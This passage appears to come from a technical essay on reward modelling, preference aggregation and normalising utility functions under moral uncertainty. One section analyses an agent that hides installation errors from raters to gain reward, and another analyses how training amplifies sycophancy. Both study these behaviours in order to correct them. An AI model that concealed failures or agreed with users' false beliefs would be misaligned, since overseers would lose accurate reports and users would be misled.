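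A reward model also needs to be well calibrated, so that an output it gives a 90% chance of winning wins about nine times in ten. It can lose this calibration as training changes the outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* compares the reward model's scores at successive stages of training with crowdworkers' actual preferences. The prompts used in training seemed to differ from the ones crowdworkers wrote, which complicated the comparison. Good calibration on the reward model's original data would therefore not have been enough to show that it was well calibrated in use.

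### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It begins with the exact solution to the penalized training problem. If π₀ is the starting model, the best trained model π gives output y the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

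where x is the prompt and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the score that would make π the best model:

r(x, y) = λ × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ × log Z(x)

Two outputs for the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the resulting formula, which depends only on how much training has changed each output's probability. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons with the usual logistic loss.

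For example, if λ is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred output's probability and halves the other's, the implied score gap is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.14, and the implied win rate is 53%. With the same λ, a win rate of 90% requires the ratio between the two probabilities to change by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. DPO keeps all of the Bradley–Terry formula's assumptions about raters, because it changes where the scores are stored but not how they predict choices.

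DPO can overfit when all the judgements of a pair agree, which is normal with one judgement per pair. The loss keeps falling as the preferred output's relative probability rises, and the penalty on drifting from the reference model loses its effect. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to prevent this. Its squared loss pulls the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios towards a fixed target, so the loss rises again if the difference passes that target.

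IPO's aim is also different because it values an output by its average win rate, so going from 50% to 60% is as good as going from 89% to 99%. The first improvement raises the Bradley–Terry score by 0.4 and the second raises it by 2.5. IPO doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but it does assume that equal changes in win rate are equally valuable.

### Doing without a single score

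Suppose a language model can give a careful answer (A), a polished answer with a subtle mistake (B), or a weak answer (C). Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, because many of them notice the mistake when they see both. They prefer B to C 95% of the time, but prefer A to C only 70% of the time, because A is rather dry. These numbers don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which the first two win rates imply that raters prefer A to C 97% of the time.

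Halpern and colleagues prove that in such cases, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each output, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the outputs in the comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, A wins 65% of the time on average and B wins 67.5%, so the reward model scores B above A even though raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out, the model would have scored A above B.

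Nash learning from human feedback trains a network to take two outputs together and predict which one raters will prefer, rather than giving each output its own score. It then searches for a language model that wins at least half the time against any alternative. In this example, that model would always give answer A. If raters' preferences among the three answers formed a cycle with equal margins, it would give each answer a third of the time. The method assumes that the network can predict preferences between outputs that no rater has compared, and that winning comparisons is the right goal.

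A general preference model can represent cycles by giving each output two or more numbers. For example, it could place three outputs at equal distances around a circle and predict that each one beats the next in the clockwise direction. Like the network in Nash learning, it fits more patterns of choice than Bradley–Terry does, but the designer still has to decide what to do with a cycle.

### Whether only the ranking matters

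Sun and colleagues defend reward models against many of these worries by arguing that the exact scores don't matter. A reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, because any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the best output first. Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler alternative, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from each output alone whether it won its comparison.

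Experiments compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Existing reward models stood in for human raters, with a controlled error rate. For each prompt, the language model wrote 500 outputs and the new reward model picked the one it scored highest. The classifier usually did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons were wrong. Since real raters often disagree, the classifier's tolerance of errors could be useful.

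This test favours the defence, because picking the best of 500 outputs uses only the order of their scores. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, their scores are 0 and 1, and λ is 1. The optimal trained model then gives the second answer 73% of the time. Multiplying both scores by 10 leaves their order unchanged, but the optimal trained model now gives the second answer more than 99.99% of the time.

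Gaps also matter when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum describe a choice between a model that corrects a dangerous medical error and one that improves the wording of two other answers. Raters might choose the better version nearly every time in all three cases, so the three improvements would look equally important in the comparison data. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such choices can always find the model that people would prefer overall.

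Asking how much people would pay provides this information, and it took their raters only about 6–10% longer per comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary choices, but the test favoured the first model because it had been trained on the same task. Their method also assumes that a dollar means the same thing across prompts, and the raters did not have to spend real money.

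A reward model that ranks outputs perfectly can still make training very slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the language model learns slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to most of the outputs it currently produces. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so making the score gaps 1,000 times smaller raises the bound by a factor of 100. Developers usually rescale the scores, which helps if all the gaps are small, but not if the reward model separates only outputs that the language model almost never produces. The defence that only ranking matters is therefore sound for choosing among finished outputs, but not for the training procedure that developers most often combine with the Bradley–Terry model.

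### Comparisons alongside checkable rewards and AI raters

Comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward a language model when a program confirms that its answer is correct or its code works. This needs no model of how raters choose, although somebody still has to decide that the check measures what people want. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that such checks don't cover tasks like role-play or social intelligence. For these tasks, they describe language-model judges that critique two outputs before choosing between them.

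These judges still learn from preferences. In the mainstream method that Wang and colleagues describe, training rewards a judge when its choice matches the recorded label. This method replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with the cruder assumption that every label is correct. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, a judge gets the most reward by always choosing A, so it has no incentive to learn that the preference is weak.

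A judge can also pick the right output for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. They identified flaws by comparing the critiques with human ones, so some of the flaws may have been reasonable points that the human critic didn't make. Rewarding judges for matching human critics' main arguments improved the judges' choices, but most datasets record only which output won, without a critique.

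Halpern and colleagues, writing in 2026, also still treat comparison labels as the typical data for reward modelling. They add that many prominent developers take a majority vote of several raters' judgements before fitting the scores. In the earlier example, a majority vote would put the careful answer first, because most raters prefer it to each of the others. These papers show that comparisons are still used for tasks that can't be checked automatically, but don't measure what share of training depends on comparisons.

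## When raters disagree or cannot see everything

A reward model gives each output one score, however many people's judgements went into it. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, A and B. For 60% of raters, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, B is worth 10 and A is worth 0. If all the raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But the average utility of A is only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while that of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4. (This assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for every rater, which is a problem of its own.)

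These comparisons don't record that the minority cares ten times as much, but they reflect some of that difference if raters make more mistakes when they care less. With Boltzmann-rational raters at β = 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins only 0.6 × 0.73 = 44% of comparisons, so the fit ranks B above A. If β is above about 1.6, the raters are reliable enough that the fit ranks A above B again.

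### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money. The hidden context here is income, but it could also be the instructions a rater received or a passing error of judgement.

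Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under hidden context, the fitted scores still rank outputs by the average win rate described in the previous section, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The best-fitting scores must predict each output's average win rate correctly, since otherwise raising or lowering that output's score would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the score, so the output with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

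The Borda count favours outputs that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this gives bland outputs an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an output can also lose under the Borda count even if it beats every rival head-to-head. The careful answer in the previous section lost this way.

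The ranking also depends on which other outputs are in the comparisons. Take the original example, with raters who always pick what they prefer, and add a copy of B with a typo, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats each version of B 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and its own copy every time, so its average is 70% and it now ranks above A. B happens to have the higher average utility here, but adding a flawed copy of A would have raised A's score instead.

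This problem arises in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble many others. It requires no extra judgements from raters, but the designer has to choose a measure of similarity between texts, just as the LESS model needs one to handle near-identical paths.

Giving each output its own separate score guarantees that if every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred one scores higher. Real reward models compute scores from shared features of the text, and Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee can then fail. The model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so it may score a unanimous pair in the wrong order if that fits many other pairs better.

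Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 70%. If the minority pretends to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 60% and B comes first. A paid rater may have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

*Distributional Preference Learning* addresses this by learning a distribution of possible scores for each output. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context may matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, work by setting these two aims against each other. The learned distributions revealed the conflict, and penalizing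 outputs with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses.

This method uses ordinary comparisons, but a single pair provides little information. A 60% win rate could equally come from a small difference in average score with little spread or a larger difference with more spread, so the method depends on comparisons with other outputs and on the assumed shape of the distributions. It also doesn't show developers how to handle the disagreement. If they know income is the cause, they can make it an input to the reward model so that the chatbot tells low-income students about the grant, but this requires knowing the incomes of both the raters and the users.

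### Recovering the types of rater

Developers who don't know the hidden context can't work out what types of rater they have from only one comparison per rater. For example, if A and B each win half the time, every rater may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

It can be impossible to tell from comparisons even which answer is better on average. With β = 1, A wins 60% of comparisons if every rater prefers it by 0.41, or if 82% of raters prefer A by 1 and 18% prefer B by 10. The comparison data are the same for both populations, but A has the higher average utility in the first and B in the second.

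A second comparison from each rater helps distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose raters choose between a short answer and a long one on two different questions. If half of them always want short answers and half always want long ones, every rater makes the same kind of choice twice. If they are all indifferent and choose at random, only about half of them do. Halpern and colleagues report that two groups of researchers proved that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mixture of rater types, under certain conditions on the form of people's preferences. Another group found that asking raters to pick the best of three outputs also works under suitable conditions. Raheja and Pochhi say that raters must rank at least three outputs, but this seems too strong given the results for two comparisons.

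If raters already make many comparisons each, developers only need to record which rater made which choice. The rater model that uses this data includes several types of rater, each with its own scores and probability. Developers can then train a reward model for each group, or adapt one to each user from a handful of choices. However, personalization may reinforce what users already believe.

Knowing the types still doesn't reveal the tenfold difference in the original example. If raters never make mistakes, their choices between A and B show only that 60% prefer one option and 40% prefer the other, no matter how many choices they make. Developers need some measure of how strongly people feel, such as the willingness-to-pay amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected. Response times may also help, because people often hesitate when their preference is weak, though a slow rater may instead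 be reading carefully.

Developers must then decide how to combine the groups' preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyze how far preference training can fall short of the best possible average utility. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses no average utility. In the original example, choosing A gives a ratio of 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

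Their raters have different utilities, each between 0 and 1, but follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. With one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited raters. This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5, and 5 for β = 10. In the worst case, then, even the best method achieves no more than 92%, 39% and 20% of the possible average utility.

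The loss comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. If the probability of choosing A rose linearly with A's advantage in utility, adding up votes would amount to adding up utilities. The curve is nearly linear for small differences but flattens for large ones, so a much stronger preference produces hardly any more votes.

If developers don't limit how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion for large β is at least about β and at most some constant times β². Nash learning achieves about β/2, the best possible. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare, no bound based on β holds, while Nash learning stays at about β/2. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

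This is a good argument for Nash learning as protection against the worst populations, but it doesn't fix the original example, where Nash learning also chooses A because A beats B 60% of the time. The bounds also don't show how much is lost in real training, because an ordinary population may be far from the worst case. To avoid the loss altogether, a developer would need information about how strong the raters' preferences are. If raters could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, fitting the scores by least squares would give the average utility.

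### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who want the same thing can still mislead a reward model if they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an agent that installs software and a person who reads its log. The agent can discard error messages, so an empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −1, whether or not the agent hides the failure. Raters who see an empty log think there is a 10% chance of a hidden error, so they value the result at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the reward model scores only what raters saw, a hidden failure also gets 0.8, so an agent that can't install the software gains 1.8 by hiding the error. Because raters suspect empty logs, an agent that succeeded could also raise its score from 0.8 to 1 by proving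 its success, so training would encourage it to give up as much as 0.2 of real value to provide the proof.

A better rater model includes what the rater believed:

value of o to the rater = Σ_s B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is what the rater saw, s is a sequence of events that might have produced it, and G(s) is the value of that sequence under θ. B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. The paper also uses a belief function of this kind and assumes that raters consider only events that could have produced the log they saw.

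Let x be how much better a success is than a visible failure, and y how much better a hidden failure is than a visible one. The true values are x = 2 and y = 0. With enough comparisons, the designer can work out that an empty log is worth 1.8 more to raters than a visible failure, so

0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8

The true values fit this equation, but so do x = 0 and y = 18, which would make hiding errors the best thing the agent could do. Suppose a second group of raters have learned that the agent often hides errors, and they put the chance at 50%. Their comparisons give 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and the only solution to both equations is x = 2 and y = 0.

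Modelling the rater's view therefore corrects the inference when the designer knows what raters believed and those beliefs vary enough to leave only one solution. Otherwise the designer has to add an assumption, for example that hiding an error has no value in itself (y = 0). If raters never suspect a hidden error, y disappears from the equations and no number of their comparisons can determine it.

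The extra data would record what each rater saw and how likely they thought a hidden error was. A single number for suspicion may not be enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that raters may interpret an empty log differently depending on what came before it. Showing some raters the full record of events is probably simpler, since they can then compare hidden and visible failures directly.

### Raters who prefer agreement

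Even a rater who has seen the whole answer may favour one that tells the user what they want to hear. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, often gets worse after preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias in raters can cause this increase.

They measure the bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, this equals the gap between the average scores of the agreeing and correcting answers. Raters can prefer agreement most of the time and still have a bias towards correction by this measure. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the error is glaring. They win 54% of all comparisons, but the average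 log-odds is about −0.1.

Training then amplifies any advantage that agreement has in the scores. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a false belief, and let λ be the strength of the drift penalty. After training to the optimum:

new probability of agreeing = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(score/λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose p is 0.3 and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The probability of agreeing then rises to 0.41 with λ = 1 and to 0.98 with λ = 0.1.

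To see how common such advantages are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This supports the account of how training amplifies a gap in the scores, but it is weaker evidence about where the gap comes from, because the experiment measured reward models and not the raters behind them.

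Reward scores can also fail to reflect raters' preferences when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In a counterexample from the paper, a and b are agreeing answers and c and d are correcting ones. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%. Their strong preference for b over d gives them an overall bias of 0.32 towards agreement, although they favour the correcting answer in each of the other three mixed pairs. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best-fitting scores favour correction by about 0.07 on average. The error is harmless here, but if the labels of the two groups were swapped, raters would be biased towards correction while the reward model favoured agreement.

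A large enough bias does carry over to the scores. If the true and fitted win rates all lie between 10% and 90%, and the fit is wrong by an average of 2 percentage points on mixed pairs, a bias above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 guarantees that the reward model favours agreement. To measure this error, developers need repeated judgements of the same mixed pairs. If the error is large, they could use a model that predicts each pair directly and can represent cycles, which would fix the misfit but still reproduce the raters' bias.

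Correcting the bias itself requires a separate term for agreement in the rater model, to account for raters choosing an answer partly because it flatters the user. Developers could estimate this term from questions with known answers, by checking how often raters prefer an agreeable falsehood to an equally well-written correction. As with length, developers would have to assume that this preference is a mistake.

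Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage, so the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. The method requires developers to know which prompts contain false beliefs and to have a detector for agreement that stays reliable while the model trains against it. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is the smallest correction that prevents an increase in this agreement, but they do not test it in training. In earlier experiments, Papadatos and Freedman found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the penalized score was used to choose the best of several answers.

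Part of the bias may come from having people rate answers to their own questions, since they may share a misconception in the question and prefer the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate raters would reduce sycophancy. Developers could test this by having both the askers and separate raters compare the same pairs of answers.

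## Putting candidate utility functions on a common scale

An agent can meaningfully average utility functions, whether across raters or across candidate objectives for one person, only if a unit of utility is the same size in all of them. A utility function doesn't fix the size of its unit, because it represents how someone ranks options and gambles, and multiplying every value by 100 leaves that ranking unchanged. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that we cannot tell from Alice's and Bob's utility functions whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

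Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C and has two candidates, U₁ with probability 0.9 and U₂ with probability 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average of U₁ and U₂ | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Average of U₁ and 10U₂ | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Average of U₁ and 100U₂ | 0.90 | 6.72 | 10.00 |

A person with the utility function 100U₂ would make the same choices as a person with U₂. Yet the agent chooses A if the designer writes U₂, B for 10U₂, and C for 100U₂. The choice changes when the multiplier passes 3 and again when it passes 18. Adding a constant to U₂ doesn't change the agent's choice, because it raises every option's average by the same amount.

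### Scales hidden in the designs

Dewey's value learner averages the candidate utility functions in its pool, each on whatever scale its programmer used. In an assistance game, the designer fixes the scale by choosing the range of θ and the form of the reward function. In the paperclips-and-staples game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so the two values always add to 1.

Suppose the robot in that game must act before seeing the person do anything, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. The mean of θ is 0.5, so the robot makes 50 of each item, for an expected value of 50, rather than 90 of either, for 45. The designer could instead have valued a staple at 1 and a paperclip at θ/(1 − θ). Every candidate's preferences would be the same, but a paperclip would be worth about 3.7 on average, because candidates near θ = 0.99 value it at almost 99 staples. The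 robot would then make 90 paperclips. If the designer had valued a paperclip at 1 and a staple at (1 − θ)/θ, the robot would make 90 staples. The shortcut of acting on the average parameter is valid on all three scales, but it gives a different answer on each.

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the prior on reward weights sets the scale. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, for example, no candidate can value anything at 100. The designer can infer the scale from people's choices only by fixing β, the reliability of those choices, which means assuming that it is the same whatever people want.

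### Rules for rescaling

A normalization rule divides each candidate by a measure of its own spread, s(U), before the agent averages:

value of option x = Σ_U P(U) × U(x) / s(U)

If the designer multiplies U₂ by 100, s(U₂) also becomes 100 times larger, so the agent's choice stays the same. The table lists six rules and the spread each one gives in the example.

| Rule | s(U) | s(U₁) | s(U₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
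| Range | Best value − worst value | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | √(average of (U(x) − mean)²), the standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Mean-max | Best value − mean value | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Mean-min | Mean value − worst value | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median value | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean difference | Average distance between two different options | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, all six rules lead the agent to choose A. The rules can disagree when the candidate utility functions have differently distributed values.

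Much of the work on these rules comes from moral philosophy, where the candidates are moral theories and the question is how to act when unsure which is right. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the rules by whether equally probable theories get "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions. Range normalization fails this test when one theory sorts everything into two groups. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. She could save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad as going from the best utilitarian outcome to the worst, so she must tell the truth. This holds even if she gives the second view a probability of only one in a hundred million, since a hundred-millionth of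 twenty billion lives is still 200 lives.

Variance normalization reduces this problem. A utility function that assigns 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of half its range. One that puts 98% of options in the middle and 1% at each extreme has a standard deviation of about 7% of its range. Switching from range to variance normalization multiplies the second function's weight relative to the first by about seven.

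Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the earlier theorem about planners and rewards, long favoured mean-max. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets the mean-max spread as the utility an agent would give up to take over a decision from a process that chooses at random. (For range normalization, the agent would be taking over from an enemy who always chooses the worst option.) The mean-max spread seems a sensible measure of what is at stake, but it depends on how the designer counts the options. If the designer lists C twice in the example, the agent can achieve nothing new, but U₂'s weight relative to U₁ rises by 83%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also object that mean-max gives different weights to utility functions that are mirror images of each other. A function that assigns 1 to one option and 0 to the other three has a spread of 0.75. A function that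 assigns 0 to one option and 1 to the other three has a spread of 0.25, so it gets three times the weight.

They choose variance and give two arguments for it. In one, a utility function over three options is a point in space, with a coordinate for each option. Functions that assign every option the same value can't affect any decision, and they lie on a straight line. A function's distance from that line is therefore a natural measure of its influence, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. For U₁, the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.75, or √3 × 0.43. Measuring distance by adding up the differences along each coordinate supports median deviation instead, and taking only the largest difference supports range.

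The other argument is based on how much a theory gains, by its own measure, when the agent becomes very slightly more confident in it. Variance normalization makes this gain equal for all theories. If the designer counts only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, not how much the change is worth, mean difference is the right rule instead. Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, so the authors tentatively conclude it is best.

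They also discuss the objection that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. This objection seems stronger when the candidates describe one person's wishes. Suppose that moving some papers would slightly annoy the owner under one candidate and destroy years of work under another. A rule that gives both candidates the same spread in this decision discards the difference in stakes that should make a robot careful.

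### Options that nobody would choose

Normalization can also make the agent's choice depend on options it would never take. If the probabilities in the example were 0.6 for U₁ and 0.4 for U₂, the agent would choose B. Both candidates have a range of 1, so the averages would be 0.6 for A, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 for B, and 0.4 for C.

Now add an option D, worth 0 under U₁ and −9 under U₂. D is worse than A and B under both candidates, and no better than C under either. U₂ now has a range of 10, so the rule divides its values by 10. A still averages 0.6, while B falls to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.504 and C to 0.04. Adding D therefore switches the agent's choice from B to A, even though D is not the best option under either candidate. Normalising by variance or mean-max gives the same reversal.

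Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest a repair that measures spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, which are those the agent can't improve on under one candidate without losing something under another. D isn't on the frontier, so the agent goes back to choosing B. This repair breaks easily, however. If D were worth 1.01 under U₁, it would be U₁'s best option and therefore on the frontier, and the agent would choose A again.

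Armstrong, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, offers another repair. He replaces mean-max's random choice among options with a "random dictator", which picks a candidate at random, according to its probability, and takes that candidate's best option. The measure of spread is then

s(U) = (value of U's best option) − (expected value under U of the random dictator's choice)

Options that aren't best under any candidate, such as D, can't affect this measure, and neither can duplicates. But Armstrong notes that it counts probability twice. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the random dictator usually chooses A, so the spread is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for U₁ and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for U₂. The rule therefore weights U₁ by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and U₂ by 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, which changes the original odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

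The designer must also decide whether to measure spread separately for each decision or once across all the decisions the agent might face. Measuring it separately treats every decision as equally important to every candidate. It can also give the agent cyclic preferences. When there are only two options, every rule in the table makes the gap between them equally large for every candidate, so the agent chooses the option favoured by the candidates with the greater total probability. If three equally probable candidates rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

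Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore prefer to measure spread across all possible decisions, weighted by how likely the agent originally was to face each one. They admit that this is much harder to calculate. The result also depends on when the agent does the calculation. A reader of Armstrong's post described an agent that fixes its scales before it knows the size of the universe. The agent will put nearly all its effort into the candidate that adds up everyone's happiness if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

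### Candidates with extreme stakes

Without normalization, one improbable candidate can determine the average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives 0.0001% probability to a view on which nobody should lie for a benefit smaller than saving 10^100 lives. If both views place the same value on a life, a lie is, in expectation, as bad as losing 10^94 lives, so this person should not lie even to save billions of people.

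With infinitely many candidates, the average may not exist. If the nth candidate has probability 2^(−n) and values some option at 3^n, it contributes 1.5^n to the average, which grows without limit as n increases. Scaling every candidate to a range of 1 would prevent this. But a candidate whose values have no upper limit has an infinite range, so the designer must cap its values or measure its range over only the available options.

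High stakes should sometimes outweigh a lower probability, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine, thinks there is a 40% chance that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems reasonable for this person to order a meal without meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether letting very improbable theories dominate a decision is a fault, or whether a decision rule can reasonably avoid it.

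### Alternatives to averaging

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several alternatives using a choice of dinner. Kira's options, from most to least enjoyable for her, are pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare matters, 30% in the view that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% in the view that both matter, and 20% in a strict rule against eating pork.

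If Kira follows the most probable view, she orders the pork pie. This rule is simple and needs no common scale. Developers who keep only the best-fitting reward model do much the same. The rule's main fault is that its result depends on how finely the designer divides the candidates. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so under this rule the person follows egoism. Kira could instead order the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. This avoids the problem of dividing candidates, but both rules ignore how much is at stake.

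Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the candidates as if they were people negotiating, and adapt a formula from the mathematician John Nash:

choice = the option x that maximizes Π_U (U(x) − d_U)^P(U)

Here d_U is the value under U of failing to reach an agreement. Multiplying U₂ by 100 multiplies every option's score by 100^P(U₂), so the choice doesn't change. The formula's best feature is that it tends to produce compromises. If both disagreement values in the example are 0, then with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, A and C each score 0 because they are worthless under one candidate, and the agent chooses B. The formula also allows lotteries, and with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent tosses a fair coin between A and B.

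The coin toss is a questionable compromise. People who are unsure whether to give money to a poverty charity or an animal charity often want to split it, and few of them would be equally happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. Yet the formula can rate the coin toss just as highly as the split. It is also unclear what failing to agree would mean, since the candidates don't negotiate. If the designer represents it by the worst available value under each candidate, adding D again switches the agent from B to A.

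Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result depends on how the designer groups decisions. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal probability to two theories that conflict on both questions. The donation matters more under one theory, and the killing matters more under the other. If she settles the questions separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she settles them together, she can follow each theory on the question that matters more under it, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 under both. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a normalized average, but the abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describes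 this as an open question.

Another model is a parliament, which Bostrom (2009) suggested as a metaphor that seemed roughly right and Newberry and Ord develop in more detail. Each candidate has delegates in proportion to its probability, and they negotiate before voting. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, without a deal the delegates would expect A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. That lottery is worth 0.6 under U₁ and 0.4 under U₂. B is worth 0.8 and 0.6, so both groups do better by agreeing on B. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to settle on the lentil curry, because no view strongly opposes it.

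The parliament finds compromises without a common scale, and a candidate can't gain delegates by having enormous stakes. Its main fault is that it can produce the same circular choices as the three rankings above. It could avoid them by making all of the agent's decisions at once, but this isn't feasible in practice. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that suggests any way of avoiding them brings another problem. Any rule for decisions under uncertainty either lets tiny probabilities of huge stakes dominate, is unreasonably timid about taking risks, or gives inconsistent rankings across decisions.

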